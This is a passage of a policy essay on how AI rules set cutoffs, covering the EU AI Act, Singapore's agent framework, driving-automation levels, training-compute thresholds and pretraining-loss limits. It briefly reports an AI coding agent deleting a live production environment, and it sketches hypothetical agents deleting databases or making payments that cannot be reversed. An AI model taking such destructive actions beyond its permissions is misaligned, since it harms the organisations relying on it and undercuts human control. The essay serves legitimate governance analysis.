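where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same kind of S-shaped curve as METR's. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. But the assumed curve determines what counts as an equal step in capability, and other curves can fit the data just as well. The index shows fairly steady progress while the time horizons shoot upwards, and Lewis thinks they are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has the same weakness on this view: it can fall steadily while abilities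 change unevenly.

The index is arguably less arbitrary than this suggests, since Lewis concedes that choosing another standard curve would leave its broad shape much the same. For Lewis, the deeper problem is that researchers design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If new benchmarks distinguish ever smaller improvements, the index could keep rising steadily while real progress slowed. Researchers can distinguish this mathematically from steady progress only by assuming that every benchmark has the same type of curve. Lewis leaves open whether a better theory might do for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature, or whether we should expect less from the word "capability".

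This argument is a bigger problem for forecasters than for people who write cutoffs. We only need to know the models' order to tell which ones are above a cutoff. A rule that covers models with time horizons of at least 8 hours would cover the same models if METR reported the logarithms of those horizons, as long as we converted the cutoff too.

Distances do matter for other parts of a rule. The regulator who required a review after a "substantial" increase in autonomy needed to know how large an increase was. If a substantial increase in the time horizon means at least 4 more hours, going from 1 hour to 3 needs no review, but going from 12 to 17 does. If it means at least a doubling, the first needs a review and the second doesn't. Distances also matter when a duty grows in proportion to a score, and when drafters decide how wide a safety margin to leave below the cutoff. The drafters have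 to decide which differences matter, because the scale itself doesn't determine that.

Measuring how long a task an AI system can complete doesn't settle where a safety rule should put its cutoff. Suppose two officials agree that a company should have an emergency plan before it deploys a system that can do a full day's work by itself. When they look up Opus 4.5, they discover that one of them meant work it completes half the time and the other meant work it completes four times out of five. They settle on half, and on 8 hours. That puts Opus 4.5 below the cutoff, but Opus 4.6 has an estimate of 12 hours and an interval that extends down to 5, so they also have to decide whether the rule applies when the estimate is this uncertain. They also need a reason to choose 8 hours rather than 4. The length of the human working day is a poor reason, because nothing suggests that AI systems become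 dangerous when they can do a day's work. A better reason would need evidence such as how often systems that can handle longer tasks cause damage before anyone stops them, and how much an emergency plan would have helped.

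## Laws and guidelines that leave the cutoff open

Officials who cannot justify choosing 8 hours over 4 can leave out the number, describe the property in words, and let somebody else decide the borderline cases later. The European Union did this with autonomy in its AI Act, and Singapore has done it in voluntary guidance on AI agents.

### Autonomy in the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for AI products apply only to "AI systems". Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It must have objectives, which can be implicit, and its outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

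"Varying levels of autonomy" suggests a scale, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) put the cutoff very near the bottom. The Act's preamble requires "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the Commission takes this to exclude only systems that work solely by full manual operation. A system that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies, as long as it produces the output by itself and nobody has specified exactly what that output will be.

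All 21 configurations of the coding model pass this test. Even configuration 1 passes, because the programmer types half a line and the model supplies the rest. Nobody applying the Act therefore has to decide which small permission turns the model into an agent. A pocket calculator arguably passes too, since the user enters the numbers and the calculator works out the answer. The Commission asks elsewhere in the guidelines for "some reasonable degree" of independence, which sounds stricter, but the Commission gives no example of a system that has some independence and still fails.

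Because the autonomy test excludes almost nothing, another part of the definition must determine which systems are covered. Nearly all software runs on machines and has some objective, and adaptation is optional. That leaves inference, which the Commission calls an indispensable condition.

### Where the inference test blurs

The Commission considers a system able to infer if its developers used AI techniques to build it. These include machine learning, where the system learns from data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, where it reasons from knowledge that human experts have encoded. A program that only executes rules written by people does not infer. So a spam filter trained on labelled emails is an AI system, while a database that lists everyone who bought a certain product last month is not.

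The Commission then excludes some systems that do infer, but only "in a narrow manner". Its most awkward example is regression, one of the oldest tools in statistics. A spam filter based on logistic regression calculates

P(spam) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)),

where each x is a feature of the email, such as how often the word "winner" appears, and the weights w and the constant b come from the labelled emails. This is machine learning from labelled data, just like the Commission's own example of an AI system. But the Commission also mentions linear and logistic regression in describing what falls outside the definition, because such models do not go beyond "basic data processing". A few paragraphs later it describes basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage, which isn't true of regression.

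The passage appears under a heading about systems for improving mathematical optimisation, so the Commission may have meant to exclude only programs that speed up established calculations. The spam filter would then still be an AI system, though the wording also allows the broader reading that excludes it.

Clearer wording would reduce that ambiguity, but the underlying boundary would still be vague. The formula above also describes a neural network with a single unit. An engineer could add a hidden layer with one unit, then keep adding units until the result is the kind of deep network that the Commission clearly counts as AI. Any one extra unit seems unlikely to give the network the ability to infer. So although the lawmakers avoided a sorites series for autonomy, they still face one for inference.

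Some of the exclusions depend on things other than how the system works. The European Commission treats many years of use as one sign that a system is only basic data processing. Another exclusion covers any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", such as forecasting that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average. Read literally, this also exempts an elaborate neural network that forecasts no better than the average. The definition also excludes a traditional chess program that searches through possible moves, although the Commission lists search methods among the AI techniques.

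Whether a system meets the Act's definition of AI usually matters little, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. But it could matter a great deal to a bank. Banks have long used logistic regression to estimate whether borrowers will repay, and the Act treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings its most demanding duties for AI systems. Whether a bank has those duties could depend on whether its regression "infers". The Commission's guidelines cannot settle this because they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also rules out any automatic determination or exhaustive list, and says each system must be assessed individually.

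### What the Act does about agents

In November 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to clarify its position on agents. Lagodinsky warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture what agents do autonomously. His concern is understandable because the definition lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, but not actions. When a coding model deletes a file, it is unclear whether its output is a decision, content in the form of a command, or neither.

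The list begins with "such as", so an output doesn't have to be one of the four types listed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues more fully that agents meet every part of the definition. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that must confirm each action and one that never does, and the reference to influencing environments covers what an agent does with its tools.

The European Commission takes the same view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for the Act. It says that agents are not a separate category because the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models already cover them. It adds that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, but that it is difficult to be more precise because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of things. The Commission calls its thinking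 on agents "only preliminary".

A model's level of autonomy does matter legally under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than a set amount of computation has systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII. According to the Commission, a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such a designation, but the Annex doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough.

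Even so, this vagueness is easier for a company to deal with than the vagueness of "infers", because the Commission makes a decision about a named model and the company then knows that the duties apply. A model's autonomy is still hard to assess, since the same weights can run in suggestion mode or unattended mode. A voluntary code of practice for these models partly addresses this. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that companies that follow the code must test a model in ways that bring out its abilities, including when it has tools and a surrounding program. These tests measure how autonomous somebody could make the model, which is probably what a regulator worried about systemic risk wants to know.

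Under the EU's AI Act, a system's autonomy has almost no bearing on whether it is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for use in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an agent that screens job applications is therefore high-risk, whereas a coding agent is usually subject only to transparency duties. Letting the coding agent run unattended would not make it high-risk, nor would having a manager approve each suggestion be enough to exempt the recruitment agent.

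This approach has its own borderline cases, because people can use a general-purpose agent for almost anything. A company might sell an office assistant that can rank job applicants but say that it is not for recruitment. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 that would make this harder. Under the draft, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider limits its purpose and consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable. "Reasonably foreseeable" is vague too, but a company can influence whether a use counts as foreseeable by changing what it tells customers. The high-risk duties begin in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

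### Does the Act fit agents badly?

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before capable agents existed. Gardhouse and Oueslati say that duties covering performance, misuse, privacy, fairness and human oversight make sense for older systems but much less sense for agents.

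The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, for instance, but accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer. If an agent allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and the prevention of fraud, there may be no single correct allocation. The Act also requires a way to stop a high-risk system. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that an agent might place orders and make payments faster than anyone can follow, some of which can't be undone, so stopping it may not return things to a safe state. They mention Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage.

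In the longer paper, Gardhouse and colleagues trace these problems to three assumptions the Act's drafters made: that a system's boundaries are clear when it goes on sale, that its risks will stay fairly stable, and that each duty can be assigned to a clearly identified company. But an agent may acquire new tools after its release, and its risks may depend on how one company's model behaves inside another company's software.

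The case for leaving the Act's definitions alone is that the legislature deliberately avoided the word "agent". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, it defined systems by what they do so that the definition would not need constant updates as AI designs changed. Most agents are built in much the same way, so regulation should focus on the field an agent works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. A company's first job is to list all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, which is much more useful than classifying its architecture. The paper still concludes that a high-risk agent does not meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace, so some agents cannot comply at present.

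These positions could both be right, because Gardhouse and Oueslati mostly criticise what the duties require, while the defence is mostly about whom the Act covers. Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards and official guidance that deal with agents explicitly, and they do not ask for a legal definition. A definition would not make it easier to say what an accurate allocation of housing is, or to recall a payment. But the vagueness would return if the standards had special provisions for agents, because a company would need to know whether those provisions applied to it. The drafters could avoid this by tying each provision to a feature that causes the difficulty. For example, a provision on payments that cannot be reversed could apply to any system that makes them.

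### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched a framework specifically for agents in January 2026. The official announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that want to deploy agents responsibly. Raji and Bashir's research review, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), found no other formal framework devoted to agents.

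The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that there is no consensus on what an agent is. It says only that agents usually have "some degree" of independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps. It then separates two properties that vary between agents. An agent's action-space is the range of actions open to it, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how much humans are involved.

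The framework describes four degrees of human involvement, from most to least. In the first, a human reviews and approves every action. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. In the third, it needs approval only after failures or at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment over a predefined amount. In the fourth, it needs no approval, though somebody may audit its actions afterwards.

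The coding model in approval mode, which was hard to classify under the California bill, fits the first of these descriptions. The framework treats it as an agent that humans supervise very closely, and little depends on whether "agent" is the right word. An organisation that uses the framework still has to set thresholds, such as the size of payment that needs a manager's approval. It can set them before the agent starts work, using what it knows about its own business, and change them if they work badly.

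Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, which makes it easier to leave the cutoff open. An organisation doesn't break the framework's rules by misjudging whether its product is an agent. Organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, so a careless choice can still be expensive, but a court would consider the damage rather than whether the product met the definition. The weakness of this approach is that an organisation can set its payment limit far too high, or ignore the framework, and other people may suffer most of the harm.

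### What the AI Agent Index had to decide

A catalogue of agents needs a cutoff, because each product must be either included or left out. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* looked for systems that had its four properties "to some significant degree". In practice, it left out systems without a "meaningfully higher degree of agency" than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could search the web. It allowed exceptions for systems that did not strictly meet the criteria, and made them only for some that leading companies had announced but not yet released. It lists 67 systems.

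The latest edition has stricter tests. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, say that they are not proposing a new definition of agency, but they needed something they could check, and a product had to meet all four of these criteria:

| Property | What the product must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Do most tasks independently, though it may need a human for critical decisions |
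| Goal complexity | Take on a high-level task without step-by-step instructions, and reliably make at least three tool calls by itself |
| Interaction with its environment | Write to a computer and choose its own tools |
| Generality | Handle under-specified instructions and adapt to new tasks |

The product also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills and suited to general-purpose work. Finally, it had to meet at least one test of importance: at least 10,000 searches, at least 20,000 stars on the software site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept 30. When a case was ambiguous, they studied the product in full before deciding.

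Three tool calls is an arbitrary cutoff for agency, but it is useful because two researchers who watch the same product are likely to count the same number of calls, though they might disagree about whether the product makes them "reliably". The autonomy criterion is harder to apply. Staufer and colleagues describe it using level 3, the middle of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, and match it to level 2 on another research group's scale, so a law that required "level 2 autonomy" would have to name the scale.

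The index also shows that a cutoff that is sensible for one purpose can be a poor fit for another. It includes Claude Code, because people can use it for general tasks by having it write code, but excludes GitHub Copilot as a coding-only tool. That is reasonable for an index meant to describe the agents with the broadest influence. A safety rule with the same criterion would exempt a coding-only agent that could delete a company's database, and might also exempt a dangerous agent from an obscure start-up. In the index, a bad decision would at worst leave the list incomplete, and Staufer and colleagues provide a form for corrections.

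### Who should decide the borderline cases?

Legal theorists have long argued about whether laws should contain vague words. The usual starting point is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is in the core of the word "vehicle", where the rule plainly applies. Roller skates and toy cars are in the penumbra, where the word doesn't settle whether the rule applies and a judge has to choose, guided by the rule's purpose. In Hart's terms, unattended mode is in the core of "autonomous" and approval mode is in the penumbra.

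Hart thought penumbras were partly a benefit, since legislators cannot foresee every case and may not know what they want until one arises. The AI Act is a fairly good example, because if its drafters had defined autonomy precisely in 2021, they would probably have had chatbots and recommendation systems in mind. Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart, doubted that even a rule's core cases can be identified without considering its purpose. He asked whether the rule against vehicles in the park would exclude a working military truck mounted there as a war memorial. A similar case for autonomy would be a model that works unattended for a week inside a sealed simulation. The model is highly autonomous, but there is no obvious reason for a rule meant to protect customers' data to cover it.

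Timothy Endicott defends vague words more actively, arguing that precision can itself be arbitrary. A law that forbade parents to leave a child under twelve alone would punish some harmless absences and permit some dangerous ones, and a vague ban on neglect avoids both mistakes. In an earlier thesis, Endicott (1997) argued that lawmakers cannot eliminate vagueness from law, and that the cases it leaves unsettled are neither trivial nor marginal. The Commission's attempt to clarify "autonomy" illustrates the difficulty of eliminating vagueness, since it produced another vague phrase, "some reasonable degree of independence".

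Jeremy Waldron argues that a vague standard can guide people by making them think. A driver told to go at a reasonable speed has to consider the rain, traffic and state of the road, while a driver told to stay below 50 may just watch the speedometer. One use of "autonomy" in the AI Act works the same way. The European Commission says that providers should consider a system's level of autonomy when they design human oversight for it. A company can follow that advice without knowing where autonomy begins, because a little more autonomy calls for a little more oversight.

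Waldron's defence is weaker when the vague word determines whether a rule applies at all. Suppose a law required a licence for every "substantially autonomous" system. The company with approval mode could think carefully about its product, as Waldron wants, and still not know whether it needed a licence. It would have to pay for a licence it might not need, or release the product without one and risk a fine. A large developer can hire lawyers to argue about "substantially", but a small one may drop the product.

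Roy Sorensen goes further and denies that vagueness has any function in law. He thinks it makes sense for a legislature to leave a question to a judge if the judge could find the answer by investigating. If a company refuses to say whether its assistant sends messages without approval, for example, a court can order it to produce the logs. But no investigation can settle an absolute borderline case. A judge who announces that approval mode "is" autonomous is pretending to have discovered something, which Sorensen regards as a kind of lying. On this view, people who praise vague laws are usually praising their generality.

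Sorensen seems to be right that the main success of the AI Act's definition, covering agents its drafters had not imagined, came from its extreme breadth. Its vagueness about regression did not help, and has left banks unsure what it covers. The charge that judges lie is less convincing, because a judge can admit that a vague word leaves the case open and then decide it by the law's purpose. But if judges will do that, a legislature could drop the vague word and openly give somebody the power to decide. Annex XIII comes close to this, since the Commission designates the models and considers autonomy as one factor.

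The philosopher Stephen Schiffer concluded that theories of vagueness have no implications for legal theory. If he is right, judges can decide such cases without knowing which theory is correct. Silk, who discusses the same question, recommends distinguishing between what a word conventionally means, what determines the content of the law, and how judges ought to interpret the law. An epistemicist judge would believe that "autonomous" has a hidden boundary, while a supervaluationist judge would believe that it has a gap. Both would acquit the company with approval mode if their legal system tells judges to resolve doubts in favour of the accused.

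### Deciding before or after

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow shifted the debate from how laws are worded to when their content is decided. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), he calls a law a rule if lawmakers decide its content before people act, and a standard if a court or agency decides it afterwards. "No unattended operation for more than 8 hours" is a rule, and "no excessive autonomy" is a standard. Someone has to work out how much autonomy is acceptable in either case. The government pays for that work once under a rule, while under a standard companies repeatedly pay lawyers to predict the answer and courts repeatedly pay to reach it.

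A rule is therefore a better investment when many people will use it. Suppose a regulator would have to spend €5 million on research to find a good numerical test for autonomy, after which each company could check a product for €2,000. A vague standard would cost only €500,000 to draft, but each product would need €20,000 of legal advice. For n products, the rule is cheaper if

5,000,000 + 2,000n < 500,000 + 20,000n,

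which means n must be more than 250. With thousands of agents on the market, the rule wins easily. With a dozen companies training the most advanced models, the standard wins, and it makes sense for officials to consider each model individually, as they can under Annex XIII.

AI changes quickly, which weakens the case for a rule. If the regulator had to redo the research every year while the standard could stay as it was, the rule would have to cover nearly 280 products a year to pay for itself in the long run. Legislation also takes longer to revise than guidance. IMDA revised Singapore's framework four months after the first version, based on comments from more than 60 companies. Amending the AI Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

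The sum leaves out how companies respond. People are more likely to follow a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires, and Kaplow counts this in favour of rules. A company that can look up "8 hours" will probably set its software to stop in time, but one that would have to pay €20,000 to learn what "excessive" means may just guess. The sum also leaves out the harm done while everyone waits for a decision. If an agent sends a customer the wrong refund, a court can sort it out a year later and the judgment will help the next company, but that is too late if the first case to reach the court is about an agent that has shut down a hospital.

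Kaplow also separates the timing of a decision from its level of detail, which people often confuse. Rules can be detailed, though their critics tend to compare a crude rule with a subtle standard and then blame the rule for covering harmless systems and missing dangerous ones. A detailed rule could allow 8 unattended hours for a model that only edits files, one hour for a model that can send data out, and none for a model that can make payments. This would fit the risks better than a single number, but companies would need longer to read it, and the regulator would need evidence for three cutoffs instead of one.

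## Cutoffs set by a proxy: driving levels, training compute and pretraining loss

An 8-hour limit on unattended work uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that replaces the property the rule's writers care about. They want to keep a model from doing damage before anyone notices. The ninth hour isn't especially dangerous, but hours are much easier to count than unnoticed damage.

This convenience comes with two kinds of error. An 8-hour limit catches a model that spends all night on the nearly harmless task of tidying comments in a test file, but misses one that deletes the customer database in its first ten minutes. Lawyers call these errors over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Shortening the limit to 4 hours would catch more of the dangerous systems but also more of the harmless ones, so moving the cutoff mostly exchanges one error for the other. A proxy that tracks the danger more closely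 can reduce both.

### Who has to watch the road

Regulators of self-driving cars have for years used a proxy for autonomy, the J3016 standard from the engineering society SAE International. It sorts driving systems into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive itself wherever a person could). *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites the standard as evidence that such a scale can be a basis for regulation where safety is critical.

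Legally, the most important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must always watch the road and step in whenever necessary, even if the car gives no warning. Under certain conditions, a Level 3 system does all the driving, including watching for hazards. The driver may then look away, but must take over when the car signals them to.

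Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns a car's level according to what it designed the system to do, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car that goes a year without its driver having to intervene is still a Level 2 car. Even if engineers improved it in a thousand small steps, it would reach Level 3 only when the manufacturer took over responsibility for watching the road. A sorites series of slightly better cars therefore doesn't blur the line between the two levels.

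California's rules for autonomous vehicles apply from Level 3 up. A manufacturer needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test one of these vehicles on public roads or to sell it for use there. In 2023 Mercedes-Benz got a permit for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that worked on certain freeways at up to 40 miles an hour. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) attempts whole journeys, including city streets, and most people would say that it does more by itself than Drive Pilot. But Tesla requires drivers to keep watching, so the system is at Level 2 and needs no such permit.

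A car can be above the level that requires a permit even when a person is watching the road. In December 2016, Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that an employee behind each wheel was monitoring the car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of all 16 cars, and Uber later got a permit. J3016 supports the department's position, because a prototype designed to drive itself keeps its higher level even while a safety driver supervises it. The level therefore depends on what the maker intends, which is harder to check than whether somebody is sitting in the driver's seat.

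Tesla told the department in 2020 that its system was at Level 2. In January 2022 the department said it was reconsidering whether its rules for autonomous vehicles should apply, citing videos of dangerous use and federal investigations. That July it brought a formal case about advertising instead, accusing Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive, and gave Tesla time to change it before any suspension of its licence to sell cars. In February 2026 the department dropped the threatened suspension because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. The case did not change the systems' Level 2 classification.

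Britain uses a similar cutoff to assign liability. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives in self-driving mode. The manufacturer or software developer is liable instead. Insurers compensate victims promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the crash.

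The British test also depends on monitoring. A car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. However, the government must first authorise the car as safe and legal, so a manufacturer cannot make its car legally self-driving just by declaring it so. A manufacturer can still choose not to apply, and has a reason not to, because authorisation would make it liable for the driving.

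A software company could use the same approach. Suppose a rule on autonomous agents exempted every system whose maker requires a human to check each change. A coding model in approval mode would be exempt even if the programmer approved 300 changes an hour without reading them. A regulator could instead measure how long people take to approve a change, or plant mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch. These tests come closer to measuring what the regulator cares about, but they cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how many missed mistakes are too many.

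### Counting training compute

Laws on the most advanced AI models use a different proxy, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and models that took more operations have usually been more capable. For the main stage of training, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the words, or pieces of words, that it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

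That model is above the European Union's cutoff of 10^25 training operations, at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. It is below California's cutoff, since SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's training data.

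The two laws also differ in what computation they count. The AI Act's preamble includes all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but it does not mention synthetic data. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pretraining, 1 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^24 to have another model write practice problems, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the European cutoff. Without the practice problems it would be 9 × 10^24, just below. For a Californian developer with ten times these amounts, it would be unclear whether the practice problems count toward SB 53's cutoff.

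### Why the compute cutoff drifts

A proxy drifts when its relation to the underlying property changes while the number in the rule stays the same. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives an example in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan says this is because better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than extra computation has.

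In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a writer whom Anthropic had told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not trained with 10^26 operations, but that future models would be much bigger. Later models became far more capable, but contrary to Anthropic's expectation, most of them stayed under that threshold. In California, a company may count as a frontier developer because of one large model, but it must publish a safety report before releasing a model only if that model is above the threshold.

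Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If so, the computation needed after t years to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today is

10^26 / 6^t,

which is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. An equally capable model would fall below the EU's cutoff too after about 15 months.

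How much this drift matters depends on the rule's purpose. If a legislature is worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone build a weapon, drift lets more and more models with that ability fall outside the rule. If it only wants to know about the most advanced models of the day, whatever they can do, a fixed cutoff could work as long as those models keep getting bigger. Kaplan's disclosure undermines this second use too, since some of the most advanced models were already below the line. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one training run.

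An obvious fix is to lower the cutoff. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic has recommended a cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He added that the lower cutoff might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

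If the sixfold estimate is right, a tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of drift, roughly the time since California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic's proposal would therefore restore about the level of capability at which the law originally applied, but the new cutoff would then start to drift too.

A legislature could write the drift into the law by having the cutoff fall sixfold every year. But if efficiency rose only threefold a year, the right cutoff after two years would be about 1.1 × 10^25, and the formula would set it at a quarter of that. The law would then cover many models weaker than the legislature intended. Regular reviews are slower but can use the latest evidence. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting in 2027, on whether to update the definition, though only the legislature can change it. The European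 Commission can itself amend the 10^25 cutoff, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

Computation could still be a useful proxy for how quickly a company can make progress. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A rule that counted all the computation a company used in a year, instead of the amount behind one model, would track that progress better, though it would be less useful for judging whether any particular model was dangerous.

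### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a proxy that better algorithms cannot get around so easily. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. The usual measure is the loss,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token),

where N is the number of tokens in a test text that the model has not seen, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which in this case is 2. The model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

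Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't claim to know what they will be.

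Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The agreement would specify a concrete milestone, such as a successor to current methods of monitoring models' written reasoning. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

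Loss has a clear advantage over computation because it measures a result of training. A loss of 0.70 counts the same even if a better algorithm reached it with a tenth of the operations. Developers also know a model's loss before they begin reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. And a limit on loss doesn't require anyone to guess which new abilities to test for.

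Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point. A limit of 0.70 would therefore guard against surprises in general, but a company that had to stop there could fairly say that no evidence connected 0.70 with any particular harm.

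### Reinforcement learning as a way round the limit

A proxy can also fail because developers find a new route to the same capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes reports that leading companies were struggling to improve models by scaling up pretraining, even as capabilities continued to rise. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes the dramatic improvements in o1, o3 and GPT-5 to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of an existing model. GPT-5 even used less computation for pretraining than its predecessor, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

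Kaplan's main objection to a limit on loss is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combination of many benchmarks that Lewis criticised. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
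| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, with a loss of 0.876 compared with 0.902, but has a lower capability score. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have released o3. Any loss limit that stopped o3 would also have stopped GPT-4.5. A cutoff of 140 on the capability score would have stopped o1 and o3 but allowed GPT-4.5.

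Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Anthropic measures loss on different data, so its losses can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A model with a very low loss is probably capable, but so may be one with a higher loss. On this view, a limit on loss would err mainly by missing capable models whose loss is above it.

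A defender of the limit could reply that GPT-4.5 was the right model to stop first. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and later methods bring them out. GPT-4.5 might have overtaken o3 if OpenAI had given it as much reinforcement learning, and people worried about what a model could become should perhaps judge it by its potential. But a limit on loss would then have to allow for whatever later training might add, including through methods nobody has invented yet. The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, though the loss hardly changed.

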